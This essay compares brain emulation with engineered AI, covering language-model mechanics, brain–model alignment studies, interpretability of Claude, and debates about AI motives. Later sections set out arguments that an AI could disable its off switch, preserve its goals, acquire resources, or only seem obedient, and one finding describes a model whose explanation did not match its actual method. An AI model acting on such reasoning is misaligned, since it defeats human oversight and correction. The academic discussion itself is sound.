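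Progress towards emulation may also help engineered AI. Researchers will probably understand some parts of the brain long before anyone can copy a whole one, and AI companies can use those findings immediately. Lappalainen and colleagues have shown how this might work. They took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, extended it to about 45,000 neurons, and trained the network on film clips to detect motion. It developed many of the properties biologists had measured in real flies. The researchers needed neither a whole brain nor recordings of every cell, because training filled in the values they had not measured.

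The same could happen with learning. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, which is the discovery emulation most needs, engineered AI would benefit first. An AI company could try the learning rule on its next model within weeks, while people trying to emulate a brain would still need a complete scan and the strength of every synapse.

There are two good replies to this. The first is that knowledge of the brain may do little for AI. Nobody needed a connectome to build today's language models, and the brain's rules may depend so heavily on its particular cells and chemicals that engineers can't use them elsewhere. The second is that much of the work on emulation, such as building faster microscopes, reveals nothing about how intelligence works. Hanson liked emulation for this reason, since it meant a brain could be copied without being understood.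 These replies are convincing for scanning but less so for plasticity, where people who want a working emulation have to find the rules of learning and test them in a running model.

If brain research leads to brain-like AI first, most strong AI will still be engineered in the broad sense used in the argument about motives. It might resemble a brain more closely than a language model does, but only in the parts its makers found useful. A company that copied the brain's way of learning from a few examples would not need to copy hunger or jealousy too.

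## Do engineered AI systems work like the brain all the same?

An engineered AI could resemble a brain even though nobody copied one. Octopuses and humans independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, because there are only a few good ways to form an image. If there are also only a few good ways to understand language, training might lead a machine to the one the brain uses. Researchers have looked for such convergence mainly in large language models.

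### How a language model works

A language model takes a piece of text and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first turns each token in the text into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Layers, often dozens of them, then update these vectors in turn. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the vector at each position as a shared memory for the layers. At the first layer, the vector records little more than which token it stands for, but by the last it contains what the model needs to predict the next token.

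Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. Suppose the text so far is "Anna fed her dog because it". From the vector for "it", the layer computes a query, and from the vector for each earlier token it computes a key. Multiplying the query by a key, number by number, and adding up the results gives a score for how relevant that token is. Say the scores are 3 for "dog", 1 for "Anna" and 0 for "fed", ignoring the other words. The layer turns scores into weights with the formula

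weight = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

which gives 84% for "dog", 11% for "Anna" and 4% for "fed". It then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, in those proportions, to the vector for "it". The vector now records that "it" is probably a dog.

The other part of the layer is a network of artificial neurons that works on each vector separately. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the vector by its own weights, adds up the results and, roughly, passes the total on only if it is positive. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token. A program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

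Nobody sets the model's parameters by hand. They start as random numbers, and training changes them to reduce the error in the model's predictions. If a training text continues with "mat" and the model gave "mat" a probability of 2%, the error is −ln(0.02), or about 3.9. At a probability of 50% it would be only 0.7. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the error through all the layers and calculates, for each parameter w, how fast the error would change if w increased. Every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

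new w = w − η × (∂error/∂w)

where η sets the size of the step. Engineers call this gradient descent. If the error rises by 0.3 for each unit of w and η is 0.001, w falls by 0.0003. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens, mostly from text that people wrote. Companies then train the model further, on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, to make it a useful assistant. After that they usually freeze the parameters.

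### What engineers took from neuroscience

The artificial neuron goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a unit that adds up its inputs and switches on above a threshold.

Image recognition took more from biology. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the view, with similar cells covering the other parts. Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this in 1980 with a network that applied the same small detectors all over an image. For years the best programs for recognising objects were based on this operation, called convolution. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, note that the convolutional networks that recognise objects best also tend to be the best at predicting activity in the visual areas of monkeys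 and humans. That is some evidence of convergence, but it is weaker because the designers started with an idea from the visual cortex.

Ideas about reward travelled in both directions. Psychologists in the 1970s explained conditioning in animals by surprise, arguing that an animal learns from the difference between the reward it expected and the one it got. Computer scientists turned this into an algorithm:

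δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here V is the total reward a system expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, γ makes later rewards count for a little less, and δ is the surprise that drives learning. If a program expects 0.4 from a position in a game and the next move wins it 1 and ends the game, δ is 0.6, so it learns to value that position more. In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in much the same pattern. They fire more when juice arrives unexpectedly and fall silent when expected juice doesn't come. So the brain and some AI systems may share a rule for learning from reward. But the rule works for any reward, whether it is a monkey's juice or the game points a programmer chooses for r.

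Language models owe much less to biology. Attention came out of work on machine translation and has little in common with human attention except the name. Backpropagation came from mathematics and engineering and is one of the clearest differences between these models and the brain. A synapse changes according to what happens near it, such as the timing of spikes in the two cells it joins and the chemicals around it, whereas backpropagation changes a parameter according to its effect on an error that may arise dozens of layers later. Neuroscientists have proposed ways a brain could approximate this, but nobody has shown that it does.

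Running a model is also unlike running a brain. Artificial neurons pass on numbers, with no spikes and no timing. Signals go from the first layer to the last and never back, whereas the brain is full of loops that keep activity going. A language model's only loop is that each new token is added to the text for the next run. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, add that Claude has no body to give it a location, pleasure or pain, and that a conversation leaves no lasting trace in its connections. Attention can also reach distant tokens as easily as recent ones, so whatever sense of time Claude has is probably very different from ours. Language models are therefore not much like brains in their physical structure or way of learning, so any convergence must be in what they compute.

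### Predicting brain activity with a language model

The most common test of convergence asks whether the numbers inside a model can predict activity in a brain that is processing the same sentences. It works like this:

1. People read or listen to sentences while a machine records their brain activity. Usually this is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of brain called voxels.
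2. Researchers run the same sentences through a language model and save the vectors from one of its layers.
3. Using some of the sentences, they find the weights that best predict each voxel's activity from the numbers in the vector: activity = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on.
4. They apply these weights to the remaining sentences and measure how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.

Schrimpf and colleagues did this for 43 models and three sets of recordings. They divided each correlation by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation any predictor could achieve given the noise in the data. GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, came close to 100% of the ceiling on two datasets and reached 32% on the third. Earlier kinds of model had reached 30 to 50% at most. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.44.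 Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction.

"Close to 100%" is relative to a ceiling, which for the main dataset was a correlation of 0.32. A predictor with that correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the recordings.

The method also had a serious flaw. The researchers chose their test sentences at random, so a test sentence often came from the same short passage as several training sentences. The fMRI signal drifts slowly, so each scan resembles the ones just before and after it. If sentences 1, 2 and 4 of a passage are in the training set, a good guess for the scan of sentence 3 lies between the scans of its neighbours, whatever the sentence means. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, tested how much this mattered by building a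 predictor that contained no words, only information about which sentences were close together. It beat GPT2-XL, and in the two experiments that make up the main dataset, it accounted for 82% and 63% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained.

Feghhi and colleagues then repeated the analysis, testing only on passages that had not been used to fit the weights. GPT2-XL now explained about 3.4% of the variation in the main dataset. Three simple features accounted for 81% and 90% of what GPT2-XL explained: the length of a sentence, its position in the passage, and a fixed vector for each word that ignores the words around it. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that a model with random parameters predicted brain activity well above chance, which suggested that the networks' design was itself brain-like. Sentence length and position explained essentially all of that result. On the third dataset,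 brain recordings of people listening to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

In a later paper, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, the same group found that the link between how well models predict words and how well they predict brain activity was not robust in these datasets either. The neuroscientist Samuel Nastase, who reviewed an earlier version in *Open reviews* (2025), thought the criticism was "unequivocally correct" but worried that readers would apply it to the whole field. Most of the studies he checked had separated their training and test data properly. The paper's datasets were also small and unusual, with five to ten people reading mostly isolated sentences or short passages. He noted that other researchers had found the link in recordings from about 100 people, and again in people who each listened to five hours of stories. Feghhi and colleagues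 say that complex features may matter much more in datasets with more recordings per person.

Later studies have used stronger tests. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes language models as the best available models of the brain's language network, a group of areas that respond to language. In one experiment, researchers used a model to choose sentences that should strongly excite or suppress this network, and the sentences had those effects in new participants. The response depended mainly on how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. In another experiment, researchers searched 18 language models for units that respond more to sentences than to strings of nonsense words, the same contrast neuroscientists use to find the language network in a person. Switching these units off damaged the models' language far more than switching off random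 ones. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that the correlations between models and brain activity held under several changes of method and depended on training on human language.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) describes a language model trained to be bad at predicting the brain activity of people reading *Harry Potter*. The training made it worse at linguistic tasks than a comparison model that could still predict this activity. That may show that language requires brain-like processing. But the easiest way to stop a model predicting brain activity may be to remove information about what words mean, and any system needs that information to handle language, whether or not it works like the brain.

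This ambiguity affects every study of this kind. To predict well, a model needs only to contain the right information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. A train timetable, for example, predicts very well when a platform will be crowded without modelling the passengers. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) therefore separates a good prediction score from evidence of shared organisation or a shared mechanism, which needs further tests. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* makes a similar point with vision models. The study used each of twenty models in turn to generate artificial judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out, then checked whether the same model fit those judgments best. Sometimes a different model fit them better than the one that had generated them.

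### Do all good models form the same picture of the world?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader convergence in 2024. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that as AI models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they differ in design and one learns from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If the hypothesis is right and covers brains too, engineered AI should come to represent the world more like we do.

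Testing it requires a way to compare vectors from models that have nothing in common. A popular measure is based on which things each model treats as similar. Researchers might give 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they would list the ten others whose vectors are closest to it in the vision model, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If three of the ten match, the score is 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. Using measures of this kind, Huh and colleagues found that more capable models agree more.

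Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some of this agreement comes from size, because larger models score higher on many measures even by chance. They estimated the chance part by shuffling the pairs, so that a photograph of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge. After they corrected for this, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items lost most of their upward trend. Agreement on which items are nearest neighbours remained, but agreement on their distances did not. Two models might both put dogs next to wolves but differ on how close they are and on where both stand in relation to bridges.

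This result may not be final. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can remove a real trend, because Gröger and colleagues applied it to the highest score found across many layers. They consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence in general already overwhelming but notes that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to. One candidate is people's description of the world rather than the world itself, since people took the photographs, wrote the captions and chose what to show and say.

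*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reasons that if brains were part of the same trend, better models should also predict brain activity better. They do up to a point, but *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models have, predict fMRI recordings as well as larger ones do. Either models stop becoming more brain-like quite early, or fMRI is too noisy to show further improvement.

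### A workspace in Claude

Gurnee and colleagues offer better evidence, because they changed a model's internals and observed the effects. They were testing for a structure that some neuroscientists believe underlies conscious thought in people. According to global workspace theory, specialised circuits do most of the brain's work without our noticing. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many circuits can use it, and we can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

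To look for something similar in Claude, they built a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer it computes

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

where h is the vector at that layer and h_final is the vector at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They took the average over 1,000 texts. J shows how a small change to h tends to affect what the model will say, now or later, whatever the topic. From it they could find, for each word in the vocabulary, a pattern in h that makes the model ready to say that word. They call the part of the activity made up of a few such patterns the J-space.

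They then gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". With the lens, they found "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

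The J-space also seems to matter much more for some tasks than for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. Global workspace theory predicts this sort of division, in which routine work doesn't need the workspace but reports and deliberate reasoning do.

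The tool may have found words only because it was designed to find them. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside contained only 6 to 7% of the variation, but when they swapped it, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the part outside.

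Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, regard the finding as a landmark. They see many similarities and think a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible reasoning, but they also list differences. In a human brain, information enters the workspace abruptly, about a quarter of a second after a stimulus, and loops between brain areas keep it there. Claude has no such loops, and evidence that information enters its workspace abruptly is still preliminary. The J-space can hold about 25 words at once, though these may amount to only about six separate ideas. Most estimates of human working memory are three or four items.

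Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in seeing their theory confirmed, and Anthropic was studying its own models. Still, this is the best evidence so far that an engineered system has come to organise thought partly as the brain does. Nobody designed Claude to have a workspace. Training on human writing may have helped produce it, since writing records the reasoning that people can put into words. If so, an AI trained on something else might not develop one.

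### Adding 36 and 59

A model can also reach the same answer as a person by a method that isn't taught in school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two processes in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other works out only the last digit, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, for example, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

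When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the usual method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it had learned to add by whatever method reduced its prediction error, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match that method.

This mismatch has a human parallel. Dehaene and Naccache compare it with choice blindness, in which people defend a choice they never made. In one experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them a photograph of the other. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they had preferred the face they were handed. But people describe slow, step-by-step calculations more reliably. Someone who says she carried the 1 probably did, because she had to keep it in mind.

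Claude 3.5 Haiku was a small model from 2024, and newer ones may add differently. Gurnee and colleagues gave the newer Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and their lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A person would go through the same steps in the same order. It is less clear how the model carries out each step. Swapping one small number's pattern for another's often didn't change the model's answers, so it may handle such numbers outside the J-space, perhaps with shortcuts like those in the older model. Or the lens may pick out the wrong patterns.

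Engineered AI systems therefore resemble the brain in some of their internal representations and algorithms, but not all. Language models and brains both encode what words mean and how surprising they are, and Claude's reasoning passes through something like a workspace. The lower-level methods can be quite different.

### Predicting what people do

Engineered AI can come very close to human behaviour if trained to do so. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues further trained Llama, a language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model predicts the choices of people whose data were not used in training.

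One of these experiments is the two-step task. A participant chooses one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other, and on arrival the participant makes a second choice that may win a reward. If a spaceship goes to the other planet and the participant wins there, a simple learner picks the same spaceship again, because it repeats whatever was followed by a reward. Someone who thinks about how the game works picks the other spaceship, because that one usually goes to the planet with the reward. Most people lean towards one strategy or the other. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that Centaur reproduces this split when it plays the game by itself. Its average error in predicting people's choices is 0.51, on the scale used to train language models. This is equivalent to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 60%, compared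 with 50% for a guess between two options.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a model of human cognition, but *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people think and could fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* adds that nobody gave Centaur an explicit way to plan ahead in the two-step task. That alone doesn't show that Centaur can't plan, since Claude has a workspace that nobody gave it. Researchers would have to look inside Centaur to find out. Until they do, its success shows that a machine can learn to predict human choices, but not that it makes those choices for human reasons.

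Mistakes that no person would make are harder to use as evidence, because they go out of date quickly. In 2024 many language models miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry", since they receive the word as one or a few tokens and not as separate letters. Current models usually get this right, often by spelling the word out first, but they still read text as tokens, which people do not.

A difference that grows as models improve is a better sign that models and people differ. People read more slowly when a word surprises them, and a model's probability for a word can be used to estimate how surprising it is. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports that estimates from larger models match human reading times less well than those from smaller ones. This is probably because larger models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they can predict rare names and phrases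 that make people pause. Training a model to predict human text better can therefore make it less like a human reader.

How closely today's AI systems behave like people depends on what their training rewards, and the last stage of training matters a good deal. The Llama model that became Centaur, for example, could instead have become a programming assistant or a chess commentator.

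## What does the way an AI is built imply about its motives?

A machine can match human choices without sharing the motives behind them. Centaur, for example, can predict which spaceship a person will pick in the two-step task, but the person picks it because she wants to win. Whether an engineered AI would share human motives depends on what gives people those motives and whether anything in how the AI is built has the same effect.

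### Where human motives come from

Natural selection explains the most basic human motives. Our ancestors left more descendants if they ate when they could, avoided predators and looked after their young, and their descendants tended to inherit these inclinations. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects similar motives in any evolved creature, even an alien. It would probably care about food, temperature, injury, disease and offspring. If its species lived in groups, it might also be loyal to its own group, resent free-riders and worry about its reputation.

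Kindness has a similar history. A mother who cares for her children helps her own genes survive, and someone who returns favours is more likely to receive them. Gratitude helps people keep track of whom to repay.

Selection also explains why people's basic motives are so alike. In a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) imagines an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one individual in 1,024 (2^10) would have all ten, so the adaptation would hardly ever help anyone. Complex adaptations therefore evolve piece by piece, and each piece has to become common before another can depend on it. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. In the same way, people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise.

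Particular parts of the brain produce these motives. The hypothalamus, an almond-sized region at the base of the brain, monitors hormones and nutrients in the blood. When researchers used light to switch on one group of its cells in well-fed mice, the mice began eating within minutes. Another group affects parenting. Male mice often attack pups that aren't theirs, but when researchers activated these cells, the males groomed the pups instead.

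The blog post *Practically-A-Book Review* points out that evolution favoured having many children, but people came to want sex instead. The two went together until people invented contraception. So even a complete account of what a process rewards may not tell us what its products will want.

Upbringing and culture turn these broad drives into particular wants. Nobody is born wanting a doctorate, but a person may come to want one because they want other people's respect. Psychologists disagree about how much culture adds. The answer matters for engineered AI because language models learn from what people have written, which includes a great deal of their culture.

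### What an emulation would inherit

A faithful emulation of a person's brain would include the hypothalamus, so it should want what the person wants. Bostrom calls this predictability through inheritance, but he warns that copying, running or enhancing the emulation could easily corrupt its goals.

A small change in brain chemistry can alter a person's motives. Some people who take dopamine-boosting drugs for Parkinson's disease start gambling compulsively, and usually stop when their doctors reduce the dose. They keep their memories and can still reason about most things, but they want something they didn't want before. An emulation with a slightly wrong dopamine system might likewise pass every test of memory and still have different motives. The criteria for a minimal brain emulation leave out neuromodulators such as dopamine, so a model could meet them and still reveal very little about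 what the original person would want.

The emulation would also lack a body. A living hypothalamus receives signals from the stomach and the blood, and the designers would have to invent replacements. If they left the hunger signal at zero, the emulation would never want to eat. They could adjust other signals just as easily, including ones that make people tired, anxious or eager to please.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) is more optimistic about emulations. He argues that brains tolerate small disturbances, and that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies. An emulation would also have compassion if the person scanned did. He expects people to favour scanning those who are more ethical than themselves.

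That expectation depends on who pays for the emulations. In the economy that Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, employers copy whichever emulations earn the most, and Eth concedes that this pressure would probably outweigh any preference for ethical people. If employers made a million copies of one tireless lawyer and none of her more easy-going colleagues, each copy would have human motives, but the population would lack the mix of motives found in a human one.

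Speed and self-editing could take an emulation further from its original. Eth cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. Communication delays between chips make this doubtful on current hardware, but an emulation at that speed would live through a thousand years for each year outside, and nobody knows what that would do to a person's values. Eth expects emulations to avoid edits that would turn them into someone they don't want to be. But each edit changes the person who decides on the next one. An emulation that removes its boredom to work longer may then find it easier to remove its guilt about neglecting its friends. Many edits that each seemed acceptable could add up to a change it would have refused at the start.

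### The space of possible minds

An engineered AI has no hypothalamus unless somebody builds an equivalent. Yudkowsky argues that people read human traits into it anyway, without noticing. He compares them to the illustrators of old science-fiction magazines, who drew giant alien insects carrying off women in torn dresses. An insect that evolved separately from humans has no reason to find women attractive. An illustrator who replied that the alien would notice how soft human skin is and re-engineer itself to like it would be repeating the mistake, because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change.

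He also describes an experiment by Barrett and Keil, who told people about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. People retelling stories about Uncomp tended to describe it as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. The experiment supports his claim about people's habits of thought, but it can't show what a real AI would be like.

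Yudkowsky sees a deeper problem in the number of possible minds. Humans would occupy a tiny dot on a map of them all, and two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. Another of his essays, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, compares the word "AI" to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Anyone asking what AIs will want therefore needs to specify which AI they mean.

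The size of the space of possible minds shows that human motives don't come automatically with intelligence, but it is a poor guide to how likely an AI is to have them. Almost every possible sequence of a thousand letters is gibberish, yet almost every page in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random. AI developers don't choose minds at random either. If they all train their systems on human writing, most of the space is irrelevant, and the useful question is which minds their methods produce.

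### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He argues against the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine would arrive at human values by itself. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The chess program described earlier is a small example. If a programmer reverses the sign of every number the program gives to a position, the same search looks for the surest way to lose. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could in principle have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its final goal.

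He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for complicated goals, or a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible, not what is easy or likely.

Many philosophers reject the view of motivation behind the thesis. A tradition going back to Kant holds that anyone who reasons well enough will recognise moral demands and be moved by them. Bostrom can reply, with Hume, that a belief about what is good never moves anyone without a desire, but he doesn't rely on this. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a stronger desire could outweigh them, or the machine might be a brilliant planner that lacks whatever people use to grasp moral facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday. Such a man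 may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object on different grounds, arguing that warnings about superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine able to outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to think about whether their goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis covers only the second sense, skill at pursuing given goals. A machine with general intelligence might question its instructions to count sand.

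An AI might question its goals, but it would need some standard to judge them by. If it cares only about counting sand, it will judge counting sand to be an excellent goal. The objection that reflection would change an AI's goals is stronger for a system with several conflicting goals, as people have. Bostrom himself notes that people may decide to have a child without caring much about children, because they expect to come to love the child. A system with conflicting goals could change a great deal through reflection, and we can't tell from the orthogonality thesis in which direction.

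He also made a stronger claim, that an AI with a simple goal such as calculating digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. That seemed reasonable in 2012, when one could imagine a programmer writing the goal in a line of code. It is much less obvious for language models, which get their abilities from learning to predict what people write. Nobody knows how to give one a lasting interest in pi and nothing else.

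### The machine that never evolved

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues against fear of AI on the grounds that intelligence doesn't bring motives with it, including bad ones. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he says that people who expect machines to seize power project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Natural selection produced human despots by acting on one species of primate. An AI that predicts epidemics doesn't need a wish to attract a mate, just as a car's designers didn't have to copy a horse.

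Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book by Pinker, argues that a designed system could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They compare intelligence to horns, which an animal can use to dominate others but which don't make it want to. Even among animals, intelligence often occurs without a drive to dominate. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, whereas males fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They argue that because AI systems never had to compete for survival, their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial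 Intelligence* goes further, arguing that only a fully Darwinian process could give a machine purposes of its own in the way that people have them.

These arguments work well against the idea that a clever machine must be ambitious, but they assume that people can choose its goals. In training, developers only reward some of a system's behaviour, and the system may learn a goal they didn't intend. *Practically-A-Book Review* imagines an AI that its developers reward for winning at chess. It might learn to want to win, or to like boards with more white pieces than black ones. Both goals would produce similar behaviour for a while, just as wanting sex and wanting children once did.

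*The Selfish Machine* questions LeCun's argument on the grounds that AI systems are also subject to some selection. Companies copy and extend the models that customers like and abandon the rest. This resembles dog breeding more than survival in the wild, so it may favour obedience. But companies can only select for what they can see, so a model that merely seemed obedient would do as well as one that was.

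Pinker also denies that a brilliant machine would flood a town because somebody told it to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level. He says that understanding what people mean is part of intelligence. But he has just argued that being smart is different from wanting something. A con artist understands what his victim wants without caring whether he gets it. Similarly, an intelligent machine would know that its owners didn't want the town flooded, but it would still need a motive to care.

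His other reason for confidence is much less convincing now. In 2015 he expected engineers to have plenty of time to add safeguards, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow".

### Why a robot might protect its off switch

The main reply to Pinker, Zador and LeCun is that a machine could resist its owners without any instinct to survive or dominate. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers were very careful. His later *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) explains that a machine whose goal is to play chess well can't play once it is switched off, so it should try to stay on.

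The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses a robot that somebody has told to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot's only goal is for the coffee to arrive. It scores 1 if that happens and 0 if it doesn't, and it picks whichever plan has the highest average score. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If nobody does, it succeeds 98% of the time. Disabling the switch first would cost a little time and reduce its success rate to 97%. The robot compares two plans:

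- Leave the switch alone: 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882
- Disable the switch: 0.97

The robot disables its off switch because being switched off, like a closed door in its way, would stop it from reaching its goal. The calculation gives no value to the robot's existence, and the robot has no fear of death.

The robot's reason to avoid being switched off differs from fear because it ends once the coffee has arrived, whereas a person who has finished her errands still wants to live. If a second robot could finish the job more reliably, the first would have reason to hand over the cup and shut itself down. An emulated person might dread deletion even if a perfect backup existed, because she would have inherited her fear from ancestors who each had only one body.

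Bostrom generalised the idea in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because they are useful for a wide range of final goals. These means include staying in operation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent that wants to count sand has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because it would then count less sand. He thinks that for software that can copy itself, protecting the goal matters more than protecting any one copy.

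An agent with a modest goal may still use far more resources than the goal seems to require. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if checking has no downside and it has nothing better to do.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and his *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) compares some of them to human drives. Bostrom finds the word misleading, because a human drive is a felt urge that people sometimes resist. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would call that a drive. Bostrom thinks an AI could likewise acquire resources for practical reasons, without feeling an urge to.

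Zador and LeCun are right that a machine that never evolved need not have a survival instinct, but it could still resist shutdown without one.

### When the argument for self-protection fails

The coffee robot has one goal, knows about its switch and picks the best plan by calculation. Each of these assumptions can fail.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches. The program doesn't consider ways to avoid being unplugged, and more computing power would only let it consider more chess moves. This is correct, and it explains why nobody has had trouble switching off a chess program. But the objection doesn't apply to a robot that walks through offices, because the robot has to plan around doors and people, probably including people who reach for its switch. A language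 model that can use a computer has a similarly wide choice of actions.

Designers can also change the goal. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that the convergence thesis treats AI too much like an evolved organism, and that properly designed systems have goals that are conditional and under outside control. To achieve this, Russell and his colleagues proposed leaving the robot unsure what its owner wants. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that she wants coffee, which would be worth 1, and a 40% chance that coffee would make her ill, which would be worth −2. If it disables its off switch and fetches the coffee, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2. If it leaves the switch alone and she presses it only when coffee would harm her, the expected value is 0.6.

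The robot now has reason to keep the switch working, because it can learn something useful from her decision. The reason weakens if she often presses the switch by mistake, and it disappears if the robot becomes certain that it knows best. Someone would also have to build this uncertainty into a real system and make it last. Omohundro and Human Progress disagree less than they seem to, since he predicted trouble only for systems designed without special care. They still disagree about how much care designers will take and how hard the task is.

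The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions the thesis. He asked what an agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Letting people switch it off leads to the first outcome, while staying on lets it choose among the other three, so it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. But if staying on leads to only one outcome, it will prefer to stay on only half the time. The bias towards staying on in this example comes from having more choices later, not from survival itself.

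Gallow found that an agent with random desires tends to favour plans that preserve those desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices open. But he found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that the case for expecting catastrophe gets weak support at best. Bostrom's defenders can answer that, in the real world, staying switched on and having money usually do keep more choices open. That seems right, but how much an agent gains from them depends on its situation. Bostrom himself says that an agent may not find extra resources worth acquiring, particularly if powerful rivals already hold them. Training also doesn't produce desires at random, so Gallow's calculations are a poor guide to any particular system.

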